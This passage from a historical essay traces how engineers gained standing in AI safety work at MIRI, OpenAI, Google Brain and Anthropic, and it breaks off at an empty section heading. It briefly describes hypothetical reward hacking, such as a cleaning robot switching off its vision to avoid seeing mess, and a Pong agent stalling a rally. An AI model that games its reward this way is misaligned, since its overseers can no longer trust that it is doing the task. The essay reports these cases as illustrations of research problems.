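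The engineers could not expect much public credit, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private unless it saw a specific reason to release them. Soares argued that nobody could tell in advance whether an insight about alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. Publishing interval arithmetic, which tracks the rounding errors in a calculation, could not have that effect. Probability theory doesn't recognise images either, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. He also reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private, though he expected the policy to make it harder to attract and evaluate recruits.

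### What MIRI asked of recruits

The update's closing section was encouraging for readers who had given up after the earlier talk of superhero mathematicians. MIRI was looking for people with the ability of a "high-end Google programmer", and applicants did not need "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny". They also didn't need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience. Anyone who was unsure could talk to Buck Shlegeris, a former software engineer who helped with recruiting.

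Few programmers would meet even this standard, and MIRI also cared about how applicants thought. It wanted people who "natively think in math or code" and who took seriously the problem of becoming less confused. Soares reassured readers who doubted their credentials, but he warned that many people find MIRI's outlook "weird/silly/wrong", some of them permanently, while others come round after months or years. He advised readers who thought they might come round to read Yudkowsky's essays or his Harry Potter story, go to a workshop, or spend time with people close to MIRI.

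The first two engineers had joined by the end of 2017. Jesse Liptrap had worked at Google for four years and had a doctorate in mathematics. Nick Tarleton had been lead architect at a search start-up and had attended MIRI's first summer fellows programme. In *Summer MIRI Updates* (2018), MIRI announced that Shlegeris had joined, along with Ben Weinstein-Raun, who came from the self-driving car company Cruise. James Payor and Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, followed later in the year. MIRI's review of 2018 counts three new research staff, not including Shlegeris. By then MIRI thought it would most likely reach six to eight hires by the end of 2019, rather than ten.

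MIRI found many of its candidates through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. The workshops lasted four and a half days and were free, but open only to people Shlegeris thought were probably good enough to work at MIRI. MIRI held eight in 2018. One participant joined MIRI full-time that year, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others joined other safety organisations.

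MIRI also had $150,000 from Open Philanthropy to pay skilled people while they spent three to six months retraining for work on AI alignment. In 2018 it made two grants totalling $54,000. One went to Carroll Wainwright, who then became a research scientist at another nonprofit, the Partnership on AI. The programme seems to have helped the field at least as much as it helped MIRI.

Theory continued to attract recruits. The summer fellows programme, which Soares recommended to mathematical people more than to programmers, drew over 170 applications for 30 places in 2018, up from 50 for 20 places in 2017.

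### Good programmers who were not hired

Two rejected applicants wrote about their experience. One of them, Arthur, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic, applied in 2019 and described the process in *AIRCS Workshop*. He passed a programming quiz and two interviews, in which he said he wasn't convinced MIRI's work was important. MIRI then paid him well for a fourteen-hour programming task and flew him to California for a workshop. He kept asking the staff why they thought the danger was so great, and one told him his questions showed he did not really understand the risks. MIRI turned him down a few days later.

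Shlegeris replied under the post that Arthur was "a really smart, good programmer" who had done well on the task. He thought Arthur had misinterpreted several people, but he confirmed that the workshop had settled the matter. It had convinced him that he was right to guess beforehand that Arthur did not yet know enough about AI safety to be a good fit. Arthur went home still not knowing what MIRI's engineers did day to day. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality pointed out that the workshops were only partly meant to recruit for MIRI, and that she also considered it a good outcome when people joined other organisations or realised that AI safety was not for them.

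The other applicant, who wrote *Is MIRI actually hiring* (2021), applied for a software engineering job in February 2020 and did particularly well in the same kind of quiz. Shlegeris declined to interview them but sent a list of things they could do to impress him. The applicant impressed him by working through eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Two months later he told them that MIRI had stopped hiring because of the pandemic.

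These accounts come from only two people, and disappointed applicants have more reason to write than satisfied ones. Still, the accounts suggest that MIRI wanted more from an engineer than good code. Arthur coded well enough but didn't know enough about AI safety, and a programmer who wanted a second chance could earn one by doing proofs.

Engineering gained some standing at MIRI. People without research experience could now join the research staff, and a former software engineer decided who came to the workshops and who received retraining grants. But the theorists chose the questions and judged the answers, and they wanted engineers who shared their research taste. Mathematicians had earlier faced a stricter version of this requirement. Soares wrote that MIRI used to require an "extremely close fit" on research taste from everyone it hired, but could now relax this "somewhat" because it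 had a better idea of where the research was going. MIRI seems to have come to respect engineers who thought like theorists, but not engineering as laboratories practised it.

### The end of the programme

In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI quoted Soares's judgement that its new research had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. But he thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff stayed to try to rescue the work, some turned to other experiments, and others left because MIRI was giving up the research that had suited them.

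After this failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other safety proposals and expected that whatever they tried next would not resemble the popular approaches. The public work that MIRI found most interesting that year was theoretical. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. MIRI cautioned that its public work was not representative of its work as a whole.

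After 2020 MIRI helped set up an office for Redwood Research and other organisations, and it often encouraged researchers and engineers to apply to Redwood if they didn't obviously fit MIRI's own "far more unusual and constrained research niches". Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, mentioned this in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, where he also called its 2017–2020 research "engineering-heavy".

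Bourgon reported that in 2023 MIRI had prioritized policy and public communication over research. MIRI thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time. It had more hope, though still not much, that governments would agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, because the public and policymakers had responded to the danger more seriously after ChatGPT's release than MIRI had expected. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research in the longer run and should hire more people to do empirical work.

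MIRI announced in its newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would also leave, at the end of June 2024, because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. They had lost hope in the engineering-heavy research four years earlier for much the same reason. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group with its own funding. It praised the team's "stellar work", and the praise may well have been sincere, since an employee discussing MIRI's 2025 fundraiser still called the team "a slam dunk at the time".

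Abram Demski, a former member of MIRI, had been out of work for over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) and invited readers to pay for his research directly. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue much the same research. He wanted to do it more openly, because secret work had left him feeling somewhat burned out and he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed his progress.

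Demski and Garrabrant later joined a new agent foundations team at Resolution, an organisation trying to automate alignment research. Their colleague Jeremy Gillen announced the team in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. The team is continuing MIRI's kind of theoretical work and hopes that AI will speed it up, though Gillen was not sure how much AI would help. Gillen also thought the work was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence came soon, and that efforts to delay superintelligence were generally more important.

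## How a 2018 guide opened a route through machine-learning engineering

While MIRI was hiring programmers to help its theorists, laboratories such as OpenAI were starting to need programmers for safety experiments on ordinary machine-learning systems. In November 2018 Catherine Olsson, a research software engineer at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, wrote a guide for people who wanted these jobs. Olsson, who had left a doctorate in computational neuroscience, thought a good programmer could qualify after a few months of practice.

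### The experiments that needed engineers

Part of the demand came from researchers who wanted to study safety through experiments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five problems as "ready for experimentation today". Some of these researchers knew MIRI's approach well. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had questioned Yudkowsky about it in 2013, and Paul Christiano had co-written the paper on programs that cooperate. *Concrete Problems* said that MIRI studied some of the same issues at a "more philosophical level" and had not focused much on modern machine learning.

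"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explained its five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (a negative side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision (reward hacking). It should throw away a sweet wrapper but put a stray phone aside, even though it can't ask about every object it finds (scalable oversight). It should try out ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

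Amodei and colleagues also suggested experiments, such as building a speech-recognition system that flags its likely errors, even with background noise or unfamiliar accents. A programmer could start on that without first working out what an ideal agent is. Other problems still needed some theory. A robot penalised for any change to its surroundings would avoid breaking the vase, but it would also try to stop people from changing anything. It would be better to compare the robot's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but doing nothing may be unsafe if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

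A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported experiments on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Normally a programmer writes the rule that sets the reward, for example by using the score in a video game. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* explains that a rule that gets a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. Yudkowsky's AI that makes people smile has the same problem.

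Their method, which OpenAI and DeepMind developed together, has four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the software cuts short clips from its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, or answers that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
4. The agent trains on the reward that this model predicts, which produces new behaviour and new clips.

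The reward model gives a number r(o, a) to each moment of a clip, where o is what the agent observes and a is what it does. Let R₁ be the sum of these numbers over the first clip and R₂ the sum over the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the probability that the person picks the first clip is about 73%. The difference between two players' chess ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random.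 This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps any predicted probability at 95%.

The method needed little human time. With 700 comparisons, agents controlling simulated robots did nearly as well as agents that trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but it did unusually well at the racing game Enduro because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Contractors usually answered in three to five seconds, so each task took between half an hour and five hours of their time. For an Atari game, the labour would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run, so these results are only weak evidence of how reliable the method was.

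In the most famous result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. DeepMind (2017) wrote that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert could be enough in some cases, and mentioned backflips as an example. But according to the paper, the researchers themselves gave the feedback for the backflips.

Statisticians had used the formula for pairwise comparisons since 1952. Much of the work was getting it to run with large neural networks. The agent, the reward model and the collection of human answers all had to run at the same time. The team trained three reward models, put their outputs on a common scale and averaged them. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen, because the reward model might otherwise have learned to read it. They also removed the signal that ends an attempt when a robot falls over, since it would have revealed part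 of the goal.

Some of these choices were hard to settle by argument. On some tasks, asking people about the clips on which the three reward models disagreed most worked worse than choosing clips at random, although it seems the more sensible method. In another test, software that knew the true score replaced the human judges and gave all its feedback at the start. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going for ever. The team concluded that people would have to keep giving feedback as an agent's behaviour changed.

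Someone also had to look after the contractors, who signed up for shifts in a spreadsheet, played each Atari game for five minutes and then compared clips on a website. If the site ran out of clips for more than a few minutes, they were supposed to message "@tom", presumably Tom Brown, the paper's third author. The contractors were not authors, but several are named in the acknowledgements.

### What Olsson told programmers to do

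Olsson begins her 2018 guide for 80,000 Hours, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, by pointing out that abstract mathematics is not the best approach to every safety question and that coding experiments can help with some. She apparently expected some readers to assume that the field was only for mathematicians.

Olsson wrote for two groups. The first was software engineers with no machine-learning experience. They needed a technical bachelor's degree or comparable experience, the skill to pass a Google programming interview, and an interest in AI safety. They would usually also have to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. She told them they might be ready to apply right away.

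The second group wanted jobs that involved writing and debugging machine-learning algorithms. They needed the same background and some extra preparation, which Olsson described in stages. They should first read two blog posts about how hard the work can be, to see whether it would suit them. Then they should learn the basics from an online course or from training at their current employer. After that, they should choose an area that interested a particular laboratory, read a few dozen of its main papers and write their own versions of a few important algorithms. Olsson expected this last stage to take at least 200 hours. She advised people to email their plan to the team they hoped to join before they began studying, so that they wouldn't waste time on skills the team didn't need.

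People following the guide did not need to invent an algorithm, do original research or even work on safety at this stage. Olsson thought well-known algorithms were probably better for learning. The guide doesn't require a doctorate, but Olsson didn't present a doctorate and an engineering job as opposites. In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview that accompanied the guide, she said that her time as a software engineer at OpenAI could have led to a doctorate if she had found a good mentor.

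MIRI also wanted programmers who were good enough for Google, but it cared much more about whether they thought like its researchers. 80,000 Hours added a note in February 2022 saying that newcomers needed even less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied.

Olsson listed jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, MIRI and two smaller organisations. She warned that research engineering jobs outside safety would probably be harder to get than jobs on AGI safety teams. Safety teams were therefore short of engineers. If engineers had admired safety work, more of them would presumably have competed for these jobs.

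### Daniel Ziegler's six weeks

The guide's main example was Daniel Ziegler, a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team, who also took part in the interview. Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT and researched formal verification there, which uses proofs to show that software works correctly. He had helped prove that a file system would never lose data. He wanted to work on AI safety and assumed he should do it through a doctorate. Stanford admitted him to a doctoral program in machine learning, although he had almost no experience in the subject.

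Ziegler went on leave after two weeks. He told Wiblin and Harris that he would have had a lot of catching up to do and had no vision of his own for safety research that would make a real difference. A medical scare, which turned out to be a false alarm, added to the stress. After a couple of months off, he decided he liked building things and would try to become a research engineer.

In January 2018 Ziegler asked Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare. Amodei sent him a list of about fifty papers on reinforcement learning. Ziegler and a housemate worked on it full-time for around six weeks, sometimes writing code for twelve hours a day. They got through 20 to 30 of the papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it. They also programmed a handful of the algorithms, which took two to ten days each.

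Most of this time went on debugging. Ziegler and his housemate lost a week to one bug, which they traced to a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Another of their programs performed much worse than OpenAI's version of the same algorithm. When they compared the two, they found that small details in how OpenAI prepared the game's images mattered more than the mistakes in their own code. Someone who had only read the papers might not have known about such details.

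OpenAI and MIRI both offered Ziegler a job. He chose OpenAI because he wanted to work on ideas he could test straight away, and in May he became the safety team's first engineer. He thought he had done well in the interviews because he had practised exactly what the job required, though he admitted his grasp of the basics was still shaky.

The podcast's introduction compares these six weeks with the six years a doctorate might have taken. The comparison makes the route sound shorter than it was, because Ziegler already had a strong degree and research experience. He also had the money to take months off, a housemate to work with and advice from the person who ran the team. Olsson also stressed luck. She had written to OpenAI just when it was looking for people like her, and said her life would have looked different if she had left her doctorate in another year.

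Both were also success stories. Ziegler mentioned a couple of good software engineers who had done trials with the safety team and found machine learning too much of a pain. One of them went to work for MIRI. When Wiblin asked whether other people could make the move as quickly as he had, Ziegler said it was hard to tell because few had tried.

Wiblin had noticed that many software developers were too scared to attempt the change, and Ziegler said he had also lacked confidence until the offers arrived. Olsson replied that machine learning was "not that hard" and thought most software developers could make a similar move if they had time to retrain. In 2012 a student who doubted their ability had asked the Singularity Institute for advice, but in 2018 a programmer with the same worry could test their ability by trying to reproduce a published algorithm. The test was neither quick nor conclusive,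 since an experienced engineer at OpenAI had needed a month to debug one algorithm.

### Scientists and engineers in the laboratories

Ziegler described the line between scientists and engineers on OpenAI's safety team as "pretty fluid". He estimated that about three-quarters of a researcher's work was the same as an engineer's: writing models, running experiments and fixing bugs. Scientists also followed the literature and proposed new research directions. Ziegler mostly carried out their ideas, but he often chose the next experiment himself.

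One of their ideas was amplification, which Christiano had developed for questions too difficult for a person to judge directly. Suppose someone has ten minutes to decide whether a plan for a transport system is good. They can pass smaller questions, such as what the system will cost, to other people, who each have ten minutes and can pass on questions of their own. Enough people working this way might produce a much better answer than any one of them could. OpenAI hoped to train one model to imitate the people and another to predict the final answer directly. Ziegler said that his taking over programming gave Christiano and another scientist, Geoffrey Irving, more time to think about such schemes.

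This suited Ziegler, who had left Stanford because he lacked a research vision. As an engineer, he could judge which team had the most promising approach and help with it, without having to invent one himself. But he still wanted to do more research and develop his own agenda. He said the team could not easily replace either engineers or people with their own research agendas, but that those with agendas were probably even harder to replace.

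Google Brain seems to have given Olsson more freedom. She had spent part of the year on a project she had thought of herself, with help from her manager. She thought a job title was only a rough guide to someone's strengths when they arrived, and that laboratories didn't work like university groups, where one professor directs several students. But when she defined the two jobs in general terms, she still said that scientists had more experience choosing research questions and that engineers focused more on implementation.

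The job notices in the guide fit this description. OpenAI wanted a software engineer to build interfaces that let people help train AI, and to collect data for larger language models. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, wanted engineers for one or two years to test ideas about alignment.

Engineers received credit for their work. Olsson called Tom Brown one of the most successful research engineers she knew, and said he had previously built web start-ups. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* later applied the 2017 method to language models by having people compare summaries of a text. Ziegler is listed fourth of its nine authors in the references of *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023). Amodei and Christiano are listed last, where senior researchers often appear in machine-learning papers.

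The interview also contains rare direct remarks about status. Olsson said that she had moved towards deep learning partly for "ordinary reasons of career prestige and high pay". Ziegler told Wiblin that people throughout OpenAI respected the safety team, and that it probably helped that the team did "legitimate-seeming ML research". Empirical safety work therefore seems to have gained some of its prestige from machine learning, which was already fashionable. But these are the impressions of two people who had benefited from the change, and Ziegler had been at OpenAI for only about four months.

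### What 80,000 Hours advised before and after

Before the guide, 80,000 Hours had published a review of machine-learning doctorates in June 2017 and an interview about becoming an alignment researcher in March 2018. Wiblin told his guests that the route through a doctorate was fairly clear and that 80,000 Hours had covered it at length, but that people knew much less about how to get a useful research job without one. The guide explained how to do this, and 80,000 Hours encouraged readers to copy two engineers.

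*AI safety researcher career review*, which Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours posted in November 2021, still did not treat engineers as the equals of scientists. It described a doctorate in machine learning as the usual first step. People who preferred engineering could skip the doctorate, but they would have "less influence over the high-level research goals". The review recommended engineering as a good alternative for people who didn't want to be research scientists, and described becoming a research lead as the eventual aim of the career. It did, however, include Ziegler and Olsson as examples. One reader commented that several people had told them the advice to get a doctorate might be out of date.

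The current review from 80,000 Hours divides the work differently, between research leads, who propose projects and set their direction, and contributors, many of them engineers, who carry out the research. A strong software engineer can apply for a contributor's job immediately, even without a background in machine learning. As a rough test, the review quotes DeepMind's offer to consider anyone who shares its interests and can reproduce a typical paper in a few hundred hours, which is close to Olsson's suggestion. It also gives a similar test from a hiring manager at Anthropic. An applicant to one of the top 20 doctoral programmes, by contrast, would probably need to have published research already.

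But 80,000 Hours thinks that leads probably have more impact in general, though it expects personal fit to matter more than the type of job. It also reports that the vast majority of leads have doctorates. Although 80,000 Hours is comparing impact rather than prestige, effective altruists choose careers largely for their impact, so a job that it rates more highly probably also carries more prestige among its readers.

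Contributors can become leads without a doctorate, and 80,000 Hours now describes the boundary between the two roles as "increasingly blurry" at some large laboratories. But getting a first job may have become harder. According to the review, there are too few managers to supervise newcomers, so even people with the right skills may have to wait.

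## Anthropic's 2021 appeal for engineers and the merging of job titles

Andy Jones of Anthropic argued in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, posted to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2021, that a shortage of engineers was now holding safety research back. He told strong software engineers that the major safety laboratories wanted to interview them "today". Three years earlier, Olsson had explained how a programmer could get such a job. Jones also said that Anthropic drew no hard line between engineers and researchers.

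### Why Anthropic was short of engineers

Jones's argument begins with GPT-3, which did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. He thought it plausible that GPT-3 already had some of the problems people feared in future systems, and that solving them there would help later on. He wrote that people in AI safety could now run experiments, where before they could only predict what might go wrong.

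This exaggerates the break with the past, since Christiano and colleagues had run safety experiments on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. GPT-3's much broader abilities were new, and they made it more like the systems people worried about. Jones claimed only that lessons from one model could plausibly apply to a more powerful one, and they don't always. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a very successful experiment on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but the result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale.

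Jones's next point was that experiments on a real model need hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code. A large model has to train on many machines at once. Each machine uses its share of the data to calculate how the model should change, and the machines then have to combine their results before the next step. If they spend too long waiting for each other, an engineer can speed up the communication between them or change the training method so that they communicate less often. Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, quotes a research engineer who thought the job's value lay in being able to weigh these options. The first draws on computer science and the second on machine learning, so a person who knows only one of the subjects may miss the better option.

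Many safety experiments need far less software than this. In a 2026 advertisement for its fellows programme, Anthropic said that fellows would mainly use openly available models, or models they could access over the internet, and that over 80% of one earlier cohort had produced papers. Jones's claim is much stronger for people who train large models than for people who study finished ones. But even the fellows rely on models and tools that engineers built, far fewer of which existed in 2021.

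Jones also said that few people in AI safety had learned to work on such large projects. This puzzled one reader, because most of the people they met at effective altruism gatherings in the Bay Area and Boston seemed to be software engineers. Jones answered that many of them didn't know they were needed, that Anthropic wanted "very, very good" engineers, and that few had the right experience with numerical software and distributed systems, which spread work across many machines.

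Anthropic made the shortage somewhat worse by expecting staff to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco. Jones admitted that this rule lost the company some talent, but said the benefits to its culture had so far seemed worth the loss.

He concluded that engineers were the bottleneck. He had spoken to several other safety organisations that felt the same, though he didn't name them, and he was recruiting for one himself. Even if he was right, the shortage is weak evidence of how highly engineers were regarded, because a bottleneck isn't necessarily prestigious. Anthropic later reported, for example, that its biggest development bottleneck had become source control, the system that stores and combines everyone's changes to the code.

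The argument also assumes that AI safety is short of whatever the laboratories are short of. One reader pointed out that people disagreed about whether OpenAI had made AI more dangerous, and asked for reasons to believe that this work would reduce the risk overall. *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders*, a 2022 post from the research organisation Ought, extended Jones's appeal to designers and product managers. A reader replied that such people are useful only if the theory is worth scaling up. The same is true of engineers, who can test a bad idea at scale as easily as a good one, so someone still has to judge which ideas deserve the effort.

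### Engineers who applied for research jobs

Jones expected many engineers to doubt that Anthropic would treat them as researchers. In the kind of organisation they knew, researchers built "the fun prototypes" and then handed them to engineers to clean up. He thought this expectation led many engineers to apply for research jobs instead, where interviewers judged them on their weaker skills and they did worse than they would have as engineers. He wrote that the old arrangement no longer worked in AI safety, because even a first prototype now needed serious engineering.

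This is some of the best evidence about prestige in the post. If engineers avoided engineering jobs even though they had a better chance of getting them, they must have thought research jobs were much more interesting or more respected. But Jones gave no numbers and was partly guessing at their motives.

Years later, Anthropic was still trying to talk engineers out of applying for research jobs. On its July 2025 careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, it asked people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, and promised that they would do much better in the interviews and have as much input into the company's direction as anyone else. By November 2026 the company had rewritten much of the page, now titled *Shape how AI meets the world*, but it kept this advice, probably because engineers were still applying for research jobs.

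To persuade the doubters, Jones offered four anecdotes:

- The first two authors of the GPT-3 paper were both engineers.
- Some of Anthropic's "most pure engineers" spent weeks studying learning curves, which show how a model improves during training, and trying out different model designs.
- One of its "most pure researchers" had spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines use to call each other.
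- The new hire who had excited his colleagues most was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

The GPT-3 paper is the most convincing of these examples. The first author of a machine-learning paper has usually done the most work, and only one person can be listed first. Here it was Tom Brown, the engineer Olsson had praised in 2018. The two stories about people doing each other's jobs show that the work overlapped, but not who decided which experiments were worth running. Jones could also still tell which of his colleagues were the purest engineers and which were the purest researchers. People may have been excited about the new hire because they had needed someone like that for months, though the hobby suggests some admiration as well.

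OpenAI gave a clearer sign of esteem for engineering six months later. When it made its co-founder Greg Brockman president, OpenAI (2022) explained that the new role reflected his "personal coding contributions on our critical path" and his work on strategy. It could easily have justified the promotion without mentioning code. However, this decision was about the whole company, not its safety research.

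### The pull-request test

Jones asked engineers whether they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature for a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. His example was PyTorch, a collection of reusable code that researchers use to build and train neural networks. Outsiders can suggest a change to PyTorch by submitting a pull request. The library's maintainers review the code, automatic tests check whether it breaks anything, and if all goes well the maintainers add it.

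A serious bug can occur when a tensor holds more numbers than the code can count. Tensors, which libraries like PyTorch use to store numbers, are tables that can have more than two dimensions. The computer's memory holds a tensor as one long row, so the software has to calculate each number's position in the row. Suppose a language model reads 32 texts of 2,048 word-pieces each and, after every piece, scores 50,000 possible next pieces. It produces 32 × 2,048 × 50,000 = 3,276,800,000 scores. But an ordinary 32-bit integer can't go higher than 2,147,483,647. If the code uses one to count positions, the position after that limit becomes about minus two billion. The program may then crash or, worse, carry on with the wrong numbers.

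Finding the faulty line is much harder than correcting it, which may take an engineer only a few minutes. The engineer has to notice that the failure happens only with very large tensors, trace it through other people's code, and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Larger integers can slow down ordinary calculations, so the engineer may have to write separate code for small and large tensors. They should also add a test that would have caught the bug. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), Hume describes a new engineer at Anthropic who quickly found a way around a bug of this kind in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip. The bug was blocking a launch.

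This work doesn't require a doctorate or an original idea about AI. Jones liked the test because it was very close to what he and his colleagues did all day. He told a developer who knew almost no machine learning that learning enough would take a few months of full-time study if they already knew some university mathematics, such as linear algebra and probability. He expected people without that background to take longer, and how much longer to be harder to predict, because people differ more in how easily they learn mathematics than machine learning.

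Two readers found the standard too vague. One pointed out that people can't tell whether they could improve a library until they know it well enough to see what is wrong with it, and suggested publishing one or two difficult practice problems. The other thought there were more ways to be a great engineer than the standard described. Jones replied that he and several other engineers had tried hard to define great software engineering, but had focused on details and missed the larger picture. The level of skill they wanted was largely tacit.

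The Singularity Institute could look for mathematicians among Olympiad medallists, but Anthropic had no such list of engineers. In early 2024 it began its own contest, in which Hume and his colleagues gave applicants four hours to make a program for a simulated chip run as fast as possible. Over 1,000 people completed the test, and Anthropic hired dozens of them. Several of the team's best engineers had come straight from an undergraduate degree, with little experience on their résumés.

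The second half of Jones's test was "Tell me your thoughts on AI and the future", and an engineer passed by giving a nuanced, well-thought-out response. One reader warned that using this as an interview question would favour people who speak well, and that applicants would now rehearse their answers. Jones replied that the question was meant only as one for engineers to ask themselves.

It is unclear how much Anthropic cared about an engineer's views on safety. Jones wrote that the company was short of "aligned" engineers, but he listed caring about AI safety as desirable rather than required. The only firm requirements were being a great software engineer and being easy to get on with. When someone asked whether Anthropic would want a great engineer who was sceptical about the alignment problem, the answer was yes, though such an engineer might not want to work there. MIRI had been stricter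 about engineers' views on safety when it turned Arthur down.

### Who felt qualified

The test was good news for experienced engineers who had assumed they needed a doctorate or a background in machine learning. Many commenters on the post were in a different position.

One was a self-taught web programmer who had spent four frustrating years looking for a way into AI safety. They wrote that the community had been calling the problem an emergency while tacitly telling people they couldn't help "unless you're a 99th percentile programmer" who could live in the Bay Area. Redwood Research had just received 500 applications for a training course with 30 places, and the programmer was surprised that Redwood hadn't expected so many. Jones's post was unlikely to change the programmer's mind, since Jones was asking for great engineers and most of the jobs were in the Bay Area.

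Another reader, who described themselves as an average software engineer with more than five years' experience, asked how to become the kind of engineer Jones wanted. Jones had meant to publish a second post about this, but found the subject much harder than he expected. In the meantime he recommended a guide from 80,000 Hours. Two readers thought this guide was for people who had never programmed, and someone suggested that he had meant to link to Olsson's guide.

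A third reader, with a background in software, had been unable to choose between becoming a research scientist and a research engineer. An older document had described both as scarce. After reading Jones's post, the reader leaned towards engineering because the shortage seemed greater and the barrier to entry lower. They didn't say that engineers had become more respected.

Location or childcare kept some people from applying. One engineer couldn't move to where the jobs were, and a reader from Ukraine asked whether Anthropic might ever hire people to work from abroad. Jones said this was unlikely for the foreseeable future, though the company did sponsor visas. An experienced engineer who was raising a child could work only part-time and from home. Someone directed them to EleutherAI, which had a list of open-source projects that needed help. Another reader had been rejected for a research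 job at Anthropic five minutes earlier and decided to take Jones's post as the explanation.

### One title for everyone

In 2025 everyone Anthropic hired for research or engineering had the title "member of technical staff". The company said that large models had removed the old boundary between research and engineering. About half of its technical staff had a doctorate of some kind, and several "brilliant colleagues" had never been to college. In November 2026 the careers page no longer mentioned the single title, though Anthropic may still have used it.

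On both versions of the page, Anthropic said that all its papers had engineers as authors, often as first author. This is better evidence of engineers' standing than a shared title. But if everyone has the same title, outsiders can't easily check who counts as an engineer. The claim also doesn't cover the last place in the author list, which usually goes to a senior researcher.

The distinction between engineers and researchers survived in hiring. Anthropic said that its candidates were "strongly bimodal" in both engineering and research experience, meaning that most had either a lot or very little, and that it had designed its interviews accordingly. In an advertisement for its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, Anthropic described research and engineering as "two sides of the same coin" and said that everyone on the team wrote code, but it still asked candidates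 for a strong record of scientific research.

Piskala compared public job descriptions at several large AI companies and concluded that the roles had merged into a continuum. Piskala's evidence on Anthropic comes from its careers page, which doesn't show whether the company keeps its promises. Piskala also acknowledged that scientists might still have higher rank or pay. A person hired as a research scientist at Meta reported having an ordinary software engineering interview and then mostly writing tools and other software. If companies give programmers the title of scientist, they probably think programmers like the title.

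OpenAI also calls its technical employees members of technical staff, but Google DeepMind has kept separate titles. In 2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed DeepMind vacancies for a research engineer in AGI safety and alignment and a research scientist in safety oversight.

In April 2022, people who knew these companies argued about whether the titles mattered. Elizabeth Barnes, who had been at DeepMind, knew of research engineers there who found it difficult to lead projects because of their title. She also knew someone without a doctorate who had left Google Brain partly because it was restrictive, and who later led a team at OpenAI or Anthropic. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that two research engineers were leading safety projects there then. He agreed that project leaders usually had doctorates, but thought this was because people with doctorates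 were usually better at leading research. He expected the same pattern at OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought a company with a single title would end up with much the same leaders. Richard Ngo answered that DeepMind could let engineers lead projects and still restrict them more than other companies did, since it had separate career ladders with different expectations.

If Shah was right, a single title does little to change who sets the research questions. The account of the person who left Google Brain is evidence against him, but it is one second-hand case. 80,000 Hours found that the vast majority of research leads have doctorates, which fits either view because it could reflect their ability or the obstacles that others face.

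By 2026 Shah led DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, which told applicants that it thought of the role as "member of technical staff", though some people would lean more towards engineering and others towards science. It said researchers also had to be fairly skilled engineers.

### When AI agents began to write the code

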